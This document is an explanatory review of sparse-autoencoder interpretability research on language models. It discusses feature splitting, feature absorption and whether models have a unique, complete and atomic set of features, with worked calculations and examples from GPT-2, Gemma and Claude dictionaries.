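# Feature splitting and whether language models have a canonical set of features

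## Feature dictionaries and what a canonical set would require

A large language model processes text as long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network from its internal workings, including what those numbers represent, such as that a passage is in French or is about tennis. One of their main tools is the feature dictionary, a list of patterns learned from the model's activity. Adding up a few of these patterns closely approximates the model's internal state at one moment. If each pattern has a recognisable meaning, the patterns in the sum describe that state.

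Researchers choose how many entries a feature dictionary has, and that number affects what the entries represent. In a larger dictionary, several narrow entries often replace one broad entry, an effect called feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that three more specific entries replaced a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Some narrow entries also cause a broad entry to fail to activate on inputs it should cover. It is therefore unclear whether any dictionary is the right one. A model might have a fixed list of features that better dictionaries gradually uncover, or it might have no such list. Some safety researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking each for danger, which requires the list to be finite.

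### Activations, directions and superposition

As a model reads, it holds a vector of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the main vector has 768 numbers. Such a vector is also an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, particular directions in that space carry particular meanings, and the model's state is a sum of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this as

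$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector for a text $x$, each $a_i$ is a direction, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength with which feature $i$ is present. Their example is a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. Its vector would be the sum of a direction for tennis, one for each player, one for England, one for a decisive win and a few more, with every other feature at zero.

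The idea is older than today's models. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the best-known case, which comes from Word2vec, a 2013 system that gave each word one vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The same shift leads from "boy" to "girl" and from "uncle" to "aunt", so the space seems to contain a direction for gender.

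Individual neurons, meaning the single numbers in a layer, mostly don't correspond to single features. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They explain such mixtures by superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

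A two-dimensional example shows how superposition can work. Three arrows of length 1, drawn from the same point and 120 degrees apart, can each represent a feature. If only the first feature is present, the state is the first arrow, and measuring it along all three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½. Treating negative readings as "absent" gives the correct answer. If the first two features are present, their arrows add, and the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which identify the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features occur at once. A space with hundreds of dimensions can hold a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other far less than the three arrows do.

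### Sparse autoencoders

The hypothesis does not supply the directions, so researchers have to learn them from data. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. An SAE has two steps. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), the encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of length $n$ into a vector $\mathbf{f}$ of length $m$, and the decoder turns $\mathbf{f}$ back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

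$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{x} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathbf{f} + b_{\text{out}}$$

The matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ come out of training, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries of $\mathbf{f}$ to zero and leaves none negative. Each of the $m$ positions in $\mathbf{f}$ is a latent. Its activation on a given input is the number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$. Its decoder direction is the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

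$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second a cost for using latents, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them. (Some designs add a small third term to revive latents that have stopped firing.)

The number $m$ is the dictionary's width. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. L0 itself makes a poor training cost, because it moves in whole steps and gives the optimiser no slope to follow, so the first SAEs for language models used the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations: $S(\mathbf{f}) = \sum_i f_i$. This has a loophole. An SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder direction to compensate, cutting the penalty without becoming any sparser, which is why Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each decoder direction at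 1. It also has a side effect, since it pushes down the activations of latents that ought to be strongly active. Later designs try to avoid that. Three types recur in the literature:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to keep the rest few.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets all others to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and trains against an approximation of L0.

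Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small with widths from 768 to 98,304. As width increases, the average squared reconstruction error falls from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of active latents (L0) stays between about 35 and 44. For a single word, sometimes only a few latents contribute noticeably. In an example chosen because it was unusually clean, Grindrod looked up the word "growing" from the opening of *Moby-Dick* in Anthropic's 4,096-latent dictionary for a one-layer model and found four such latents. Their labels were forms of the word "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body.

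### Latents, features and how to compare them

The loss doesn't measure whether latents are meaningful, so an SAE can score well with latents that don't correspond to anything the model represents. It is therefore important to distinguish features from latents. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it, while a latent is one learned unit of one SAE. Much of the literature calls both "features", which makes it easy to mistake a fact about dictionaries for a fact about models.

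Grindrod illustrates the gap by imagining every English word printed on its own sheet of paper, with each sheet cut into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be identical, so a modest stock of them could reassemble a great many words, but the strips would not be units of meaning. Reassembly shows only that the pieces suffice for copying. Evidence that a latent tracks a feature has to come instead from the inputs on which it fires, or from how the model's output changes when a researcher turns it up or down.

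To ask whether two dictionaries agree, researchers need a rule for when a latent in one is "the same" as a latent in the other. The standard rule compares decoder directions $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{e}) = \frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{e}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|\,\|\mathbf{e}\|}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each latent in the first dictionary one takes the highest cosine with any latent in the second, and declares a match if it exceeds a threshold. Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. In their two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, one pair of latents reaches 0.99 and fires on the same text. A latent for the phrase "make sure" in the wider dictionary has no counterpart in the narrower one, where the nearest directions score about 0.3.

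These thresholds are conventions. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Even 0.4 is well beyond chance. The rule also doesn't account for when the latents fire. Bricken and colleagues compared activations over a body of text instead, and Leask and colleagues found that the two measures agree closely when the cosine is above 0.5. Any count of "shared" latents still depends on the threshold and on whether several latents can be matched to the same partner.

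### Three conditions for a canonical set

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means there is only one such set, complete means it includes everything the model represents, and atomic means no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Each condition can fail separately and needs a different kind of evidence.

Two dictionaries that describe the same activations equally well, but whose latents differ in more than their order, would be evidence against uniqueness. The simplest way to look for this is to retrain an SAE from a different random starting point. However, a difference could mean either that the model has no single set of features or that training stopped at two different imperfect solutions.

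A dictionary is incomplete if a latent from another dictionary carries information it lacks, so that adding the latent reduces the reconstruction error. Small dictionaries are expected to be incomplete. Incompleteness matters more if every wider dictionary adds new information, because then there is no sign that the list of features ends.

A latent is not atomic if a few simpler units add up to it. The units must be few, because any vector is the sum of enough others, and they must be interpretable. Leask and colleagues report that a latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into parts that include scientists, Germany and famous people. From that experiment and a second one on completeness, they conclude that no single width of SAE gives a canonical set. They remain uncertain whether such a set exists, and they are right to be cautious, because all three conditions concern features, while experiments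 on SAEs measure latents.

### Four accounts of the true features

A wide dictionary may split an entry that a narrow one keeps whole. This split has at least four possible explanations, which differ in what they imply about the model rather than about the SAE.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that there is an idealised set of fine-grained features, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's width were unlimited. On their account, many of these features sit in tight clusters because they have similar effects on the model's output, and a narrow dictionary covers each cluster with one latent. A small dictionary would then be a faithful summary of the full set, and getting the width exactly right would matter less. One argument for the conjecture is that fine-grained features can improve a model's predictions. For example, their dictionaries contained separate latents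 for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. A model that represented "the" and "physics" independently could only add together two sets of predictions, the words that follow "the" and the words common in physics. With a dedicated feature, it can predict more precisely which words follow "the" in a physics text.

On a second, opposite account, the true features are a smaller set of atoms, and the narrow latents of a wide dictionary are composites of them. For example, a model could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, and a blue square would activate two of them. A dictionary with nine latents could instead have one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. The training objective favours this sparsity, but the nine latents add no information to the six features. Bricken and colleagues also recognised this possibility and acknowledged that their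 L1 penalty might push sparsity too far.

These two accounts are hard to tell apart by geometry alone, because both imply that split latents point in similar directions. In the first account, this is because the features have similar effects, and in the second, it is because the composites share an atom. Researchers could distinguish the accounts by testing whether a narrow latent contains something beyond the sum of its supposed parts, and whether the model's predictions depend on that extra content.

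On a third account, more than one level of feature is real. "Dog" and "labrador" are both features, and the general one is present whenever the specific one is, so a faithful dictionary would have both latents active on a text about labradors. If a wide dictionary has lost "dog" and kept only the breeds, its training is at fault. This account also weakens the requirement that a canonical set be unique. Peng and colleagues show that when one feature never occurs without another, several choices of direction fit the activations equally well, although they all agree on when each feature is present.

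The last account is that there is no fixed list of features. Bricken and colleagues themselves suggest that features may form continuous families, which are curved surfaces in activation space rather than separate directions. A dictionary can only place points along such a surface, and a wider dictionary places more of them, so splitting would continue as dictionaries get wider. The question of the "correct number of features" would then be ill-posed. Grindrod notes that the geometry permits this, since there is always a third direction between any two, but doubts that meaning works that way. We wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", two latents from a real dictionary. This objection is persuasive for concepts like salt, but much less so for hues, dates or degrees of confidence, where intermediate values are meaningful.

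### Smith's argument against the strong hypothesis

Lewis Smith makes the fullest case against a fixed list of features in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an essay written in a personal capacity while a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Smith separates two claims that are often conflated. The weak linear representation hypothesis, which Smith regards as well supported, is that networks represent some or many features as directions. The strong version is that they represent all, or nearly all, features this way. Researchers often also assume, without saying so, that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. Only the strong version combined with this assumption implies that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. Finding more interpretable directions supports only the weak version.

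Smith then raises several objections to the catalogue. It is unclear what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of breeds, and there is no obvious way to decide whether "greyhound" is simpler. Widening the dictionary doesn't lead to a definite set of concepts either, because in the limit an SAE could devote one latent to every data point. It may start memorising combinations well before that point, as with the nine coloured shapes. Smith compares the result to a Borges character who remembers everything and gives each number its own name, but cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system.

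Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith also objects that some of a model's knowledge may not be stored as any readable item. A chess player may keep a picture of the board in mind, but that leaves unexplained how the player picks a legal move on the imagined board. At some point the explanation has to end in machinery that follows the rule without storing a statement of it. Likewise, if the chess program AlphaZero ranks one move above another after searching 200 moves deep, the reason may not be written down anywhere inside it.

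These objections address different claims. The definition of a canonical set does not require every direction to be intelligible to humans, so the set could contain atoms that nobody understands. The "dog" and "greyhound" objection concerns atomicity, and the AlphaZero objection concerns completeness. Smith makes the most testable point in replies to readers. Strong versions of the hypothesis predict that wide or well-tuned SAEs converge on the same ground-truth features, but Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. Smith remains sceptical of a purely "atomic" version of the hypothesis, but considers it more defensible because it does not claim that humans can interpret the features.

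Peng and colleagues took up this atomic version in October 2026. Their paper is the best available answer to Smith, though it was not written as one, because it replaces a vague hypothesis with one that has provable consequences. They postulate that every vector $f(x)$ is an exact sum of directions from a list of $M$, each scaled by a strength, with at most $K$ in use on any input. They also postulate that the directions are spread out enough for the strengths to be recoverable, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs, at freely varying strengths. From this they prove that no other dictionary of the same kind can describe the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ active entries per input. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs. A dictionary that matches the original in both $M$ and $K$ has the same entries, possibly in a different order.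 If the postulate holds, "atomic" has a definite meaning that does not depend on intuitions about concepts such as dogs.

The theorem depends heavily on the richness assumption, as the coloured shapes show. If blue and square can each be faint or strong independently, no single "blue square" latent can reconstruct every case, so the composite dictionary fails. If both are always either on or off, one latent can reconstruct the combination perfectly and the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply to a dictionary with one latent per data point, because a finite set of points never has the required variety. Smith's examples still describe what an SAE may do on limited data, but they no longer show that the model lacks atoms. The theorem also allows dictionaries that are wider than the original and equally sparse.

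Peng and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that atoms exist, and that such a strong conclusion might even be a reason to doubt the premise. Their evidence is the convergence that Smith looked for and did not find. About 70 per cent of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to a width of 131,072. The models were two text-embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole passage, so the result may not hold for the layers of a model that writes text. The result also does not address the chess argument, because a dictionary lists what is in a vector, and even a perfect one would omit knowledge that exists only in how a network transforms one vector into the next.

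## How coarse features split as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues first described splitting in 2023, in a one-layer language model. They trained dictionaries on the layer's 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. The narrowest dictionary had 512 latents, the same as the number of neurons, and the widest had 131,072. Most of their examples compare the narrowest dictionary with two of intermediate width, which had 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

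### One base64 latent becomes three

In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fires on all base64 text. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents together cover the same text, and in the 16,384-latent dictionary, many more do.

Of the three base64 latents, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. To see whether this difference affects the model's output, Bricken and colleagues calculated how each latent's direction changes the model's predictions of the next token. The two latents favour almost the same tokens, except that the digit latent favours digit tokens much less. They attribute this to the tokenizer. It normally merges two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. A model that separates digits from letters in base64 can therefore predict the next token slightly better.

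The third latent fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. This rule was not obvious, and nobody had set out to find it. The first clue was the latent's strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the strings on which each of the three latents fires most. Only the third latent's top examples contained stretches that decode into readable characters.

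The check on next-token predictions is some evidence for the split between letters and digits, because the SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations and had no access to the model's output. The split matches a real difference in what the model predicts, but that doesn't mean the model has three base64 features. The digit latent could just as well be the sum of a feature for base64 and a feature for digits.

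Latents for "the" in technical prose split in a similar way. The 512-latent dictionary has one for "the" in mathematical writing, which raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary has one for "the" in machine learning, which favours "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra and topology, which favours "quotient" and "subgroup". Another of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the". When they linked latents with similar activations across the three widths, they found that coarse latents both split and merged to form finer ones. The exact shape of the resulting diagram means little, because they chose the similarity threshold partly to keep it readable, but the refinements clearly do not form a neat tree.

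Splitting could also explain why some latents in narrow dictionaries fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents are odd because the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without using this layer. In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the predictions. They suggest that the narrow dictionary had merged these into one.

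### San Francisco and the chemical elements

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for the same effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three dictionaries on activations from halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. That left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million working latents, so the largest dictionary had about 12 times as many working latents as the smallest, although it had 32 times as many in total.

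Widening a dictionary splits existing latents and also adds latents for concepts it had missed. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary becomes two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The new latents point in similar directions to the old one and have narrower meanings. Near the San Francisco group, the two larger dictionaries also have several latents for earthquakes that did not come from a split. The closest latents in the smallest dictionary are unrelated in meaning.

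Whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept depends heavily on how common the concept is. Commonly mentioned chemical elements almost always have their own latent, while rare elements usually have none. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern for cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind, and larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts. A dictionary is more likely than not to include a concept once its frequency passes a threshold, which is slightly less than one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, this threshold is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

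This rule describes the dictionaries better than it describes Claude. The model can name every London borough, yet the largest dictionary has latents for only about 60 per cent of them. A reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be specified by a latent for large non-capital cities together with one for places in New York state. The order in which narrow latents appear is therefore a poor guide to which concepts are basic for the model. That order could partly reflect the model's own learning, since the text used for the dictionaries closely resembled the text used to train Claude, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model's learning from that of the dictionaries' training.

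### A worked example with maths and algebra

A small calculation shows why splitting can lower the training loss. Suppose a model represents "maths" and "algebra" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, $\mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{a}$, and that algebra never occurs without maths. The activation for a text about algebra is then $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}$. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

$$\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a} \;=\; 1\cdot\mathbf{m} + 1\cdot\mathbf{a} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

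The first way uses a separate latent for each feature. Both latents have activation 1, so L0 and the L1 penalty are both 2. The second way uses one latent that points along the sum. Its decoder direction must also have length 1, so the sum is divided by $\sqrt{2}$ and the activation is $\sqrt{2}$. This reduces L0 to 1 and the L1 penalty to about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the single latent has the lower loss. A TopK SAE also benefits, because it can activate another latent in place of the one it saved.

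Adding two more branches of maths, geometry and calculus, makes the example more like real splitting. Each has its own perpendicular direction, and every maths text belongs to exactly one of the three branches, which are equally common. The table compares three dictionaries for these texts, ignoring the SAE's offsets and the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

| Dictionary | Latents | Squared error | L0 | L1 |
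|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad maths latent | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Maths, algebra, geometry, calculus | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Maths-and-algebra, maths-and-geometry, maths-and-calculus | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

The third dictionary rebuilds every text exactly, with fewer latents and a lower sparsity penalty than the second, but it has no latent for the model's maths feature. Going from the first dictionary to the third, a researcher would see one broad latent split into three narrow ones. Each narrow latent has a cosine of 0.82 with the broad latent and 0.5 with the other two narrow ones. Bricken and colleagues saw this kind of tight cluster in their dictionaries. If some maths texts belonged to no branch, the dictionary would keep a maths latent, but it would fire only on those texts, an effect called absorption.

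A second model might have no general feature for maths, only three features, one per branch, with directions 60 degrees apart. Its activations on these texts could be exactly the same as the first model's, and an SAE would then learn the same dictionary for both. That dictionary would correctly describe only the second model. So the split shows that algebra texts and geometry texts have different activations, but not whether the model also has a general feature for maths.

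As with the blue square, this tie exists only because each feature is either fully on or fully off. Splitting does not show how independently the strengths of real features vary, which has to be measured.

### Counting splits with sparse probes

Researchers picked out the San Francisco and base64 latents as examples. Counting splits requires a property with known right answers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a token. They tested the Gemma 2 2B SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

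Their tool is the $k$-sparse probe. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as "starts with L", from a model's activations or from an SAE's latents. A $k$-sparse probe may use only $k$ latents. To choose them, Chanin and colleagues first trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that keeps most of its weights small. They kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those alone. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of its positive answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true cases that it catches:

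$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever letting a probe use one more latent raises its F1 by more than 0.03. A second latent barely raises F1 if a single latent already tracks the letter L, but F1 rises sharply if two latents each track some of its occurrences and the probe can use both.

In one dictionary from the model's first layer, the score for L rises by about 0.08 with the second latent and by less than 0.01 with each one after that. The second latent helps because the two fire on different text, one on lower-case "l" and the other on capital "L". For N, no latent after the first adds as much as 0.01. The choice of threshold is a judgement, but any value between 0.01 and 0.05 separates these two cases.

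Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries, letters split more often when L0 is lower. This fits the calculation above, since replacing two active latents with one matters more when only a few can be active. The effect of width is less clear from this test. Chanin and colleagues report a width trend only for absorption, whose rate rises with both width and sparsity. The evidence that features split more in wider dictionaries comes mainly from comparisons like those in Claude 3 Sonnet.

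Chanin and colleagues do not regard a split like the one between "l" and "L" as a defect. Both latents are easy to recognise, and for some purposes two may be more useful than one. It is also unclear whether the model represents "starts with L" as one feature, because the researchers chose that category in advance.

The test can also miss very fine splits, in which a property is spread over dozens of tiny latents, because no single latent raises F1 enough. For example, if a probe makes no false positives and already catches 90 per cent of the true cases, another latent would have to catch a further 5 or 6 per cent of all true cases to raise F1 by 0.03.

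### Over-splitting of a yes-or-no property

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found this finer kind of splitting in GPT-2 Small. They studied sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a book, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. To answer, the model has to work out which name occurs twice and which of two positions, first or second, that name had at the start of the sentence.

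They first built a dictionary by hand. For each value of the position, they averaged the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per value. They did the same for the two names, so the dictionary describes any sentence with three vectors. To test it, they swapped one vector for another and compared the model's answer with its answer when given the activations of a sentence that really differs in that respect. The answers agreed in more than 80 per cent of cases, so a description with just two entries for position is good enough to control the model on this task.

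SAEs trained on the same sentences did not find a single feature for position. In one attention head that helps copy the right name, they spread position over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same position, and the groups barely overlapped. Makelov and colleagues could see no meaning in these groups, and they call the pattern over-splitting. When they changed the random seed or the training sentences, the position latents were still more alike across runs than chance would predict, so randomness in training does not fully explain them.

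To test whether the training objective itself could cause splitting, Makelov and colleagues built an artificial dataset of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred on $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $-\boldsymbol{\mu}$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ has length 2. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre, and they tuned its scale and threshold to minimise the loss. They compared it with a dictionary of 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from the same two clouds. They did not train the random dictionary beyond choosing its overall scale, but it still had a lower total of reconstruction error and L1 penalty at every penalty weight up to about 7. Beyond that, the two-latent dictionary hardly ever fires. More data would not reverse the result, because they did not fit the random dictionary to any particular sample. SAEs that they trained on these clouds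 also ended up with many active latents.

The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 4 comes from the position of the cloud's centre and 100 from the scatter around it. Two latents along $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ cannot reduce the scatter in the other 99 dimensions, so their average squared error is at least 99. A thousand different directions can reduce this error, and the loss rewards any reduction, whether or not the scatter is meaningful. The dataset is an extreme case, with 25 times as much noise as signal. It shows that the objective can favour a large dictionary when there are only two groups to find, but not how often this happens in a language model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that, in the limit, an optimal dictionary can have one latent per data point.

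For GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues leave open a more charitable reading, in which the sparsest description of the model's state does not include the position. The ten latents might then represent distinctions that the model makes and people do not. An experiment could settle this by changing each latent separately and checking whether the effects on the output differ. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a study showing that these latents have such separate roles and did not find one.

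### Whether the number of latents levels off

If splitting only uncovered features the model already has, the number of latents in use should stop growing once each feature has its own. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that solves three small tasks. Each task is to determine whether four bits contain an odd or even number of ones, which limits how many meaningful features there can be. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the width of the hidden layer. With an L1 weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off, though at a weight of 10 the features disappeared. With a weight of 0.01, the number kept growing up to the widest dictionary.

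The Gemma Scope result, where stronger sparsity went with more splitting, does not necessarily contradict this one, because the two studies count different things. The small-network study counts all the features that a dictionary finds, while the Gemma Scope study counts the latents that share one letter. A weak sparsity penalty does little to discourage surplus active latents, while a strong one favors merging a general feature into its specific ones. Both can lead to splitting, so adjusting the penalty is unlikely to remove it in a model with many general and specific features. A plateau is possible, as the small network shows, but the researchers there knew roughly where it should be.

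Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, changed the method instead of the penalty, dividing up a model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, rather than its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and look for pieces such that only a few matter on any input. Removing any combination of the others must barely change the output, even if the combination is the most damaging one that an adversarial search can find. This requirement should discourage splitting, because if two narrow pieces were near-copies of one mechanism, both would act on the same input, and removing the supposedly idle one would change the output.

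They compared these pieces with the latents of transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The weight pieces showed less splitting than the latents. The model was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, and a piece of a weight matrix is a step in a computation rather than a feature (a property the model represents), so the result does not show how many features the model has. But both methods described the same model, so the difference in splitting must come from the methods.

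## How specific features absorb general ones

In feature absorption, a broad latent stays in the dictionary but does not activate on the inputs that a narrower latent covers. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, found their main example in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, an average of 59 of which are active on each input.

### Why the S latent is silent on "short"

One latent in that dictionary seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, another latent fires that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word.

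To locate the information about the letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise S words from the model's activations. The probe's weights give a direction for "starts with S". The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the figure for the main S latent, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly. A latent's contribution along a direction is its activation times its cosine with that direction, so the two latents contribute roughly equally to "starts with S".

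A matching direction does not prove that the model uses it, so Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter and set each active latent to zero in turn. Each time, they compared the model's score for S with its average score for the other 25 letters. Removing the "short" latent cut S's lead by more than 6 points, while removing any other latent changed it by less than half a point. When they took the S component out of the "short" latent's direction and repeated the test, removing the latent had no significant effect. So the model's answer depends on the S component of the "short" latent, not on the rest of what that latent represents.

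### How absorption reduces L0

A small calculation shows what an SAE gains from this arrangement. Suppose that 10 per cent of tokens start with S and 1 per cent are the word "short" (far more than in real text). Suppose also that the model represents these two properties by perpendicular unit vectors, $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, so its activation on "short" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$. The table shows which latents are active in each case.

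| Token | Share of tokens | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S, but is not "short" | 9% | S | S |
| "short" | 1% | S and "short" | "short" only |
| Anything else | 90% | neither | neither |
| **Average L0** | | 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = **0.11** | 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = **0.10** |

As with maths and algebra, a single latent along $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$ reconstructs the activation exactly and lowers the L1 penalty, here from 0.11 to about 0.104. The S latent has to stay off when "short" appears. The encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the activation with $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{w}$, which is 1 for an ordinary S word and 0 for "short".

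Absorption reduces L0 by the frequency of the specific feature. In this example the S latent still has perfect precision, but its recall has dropped to 90 per cent. Each additional S word with its own absorbing latent lowers recall further. If every S word had one, the S latent would never fire, and the split would be complete, as in the maths example.

To test whether training produces absorption, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents on them. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, the general latent stopped firing when the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. Chanin and colleagues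 also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy.

### The first-letter test

As in the count of splits, using first letters gives every token a right answer. A short program can label the whole vocabulary by first letter, whereas people would disagree about many cases of a concept like sarcasm. Gemma 2 2B also names first letters reliably, so its activations must contain that information.

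The prompts contain a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model must give. Chanin and colleagues recorded the activations at the new word. They trained one probe per letter on 80 per cent of the tokens and ran all their tests on the remaining 20 per cent.

They then looked for the latent that best matched each probe, and usually one or two stood out clearly. These latents did not reach the probes' F1 in any dictionary. At low L0 they gave few false alarms but missed many words, and at high L0 the reverse was true. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labels and the SAEs were not, but it does show that a single direction can detect a letter better than any of these latents.

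Besides the Gemma Scope dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs that they had trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted absorbed tokens in four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents. These are the best single latent and any others that $k$-sparse probing identifies as a split, so that a division between "l" and "L" does not count as absorption.
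2. Collect the tokens on which all the main latents are silent although the probe gives the right letter. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's correct answer.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1 point and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

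The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens of that letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

If the probe recognises 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 100 of those 150 pass the fourth step, the rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10 per cent.

The cosine threshold is so low that some random directions would pass it. Chanin and colleagues use it only to discard obviously irrelevant latents with little computation, and most of the absorbing latents they found score between 0.05 and 0.15. They identify absorbing latents mainly by requiring a dominant effect on the model's answer.

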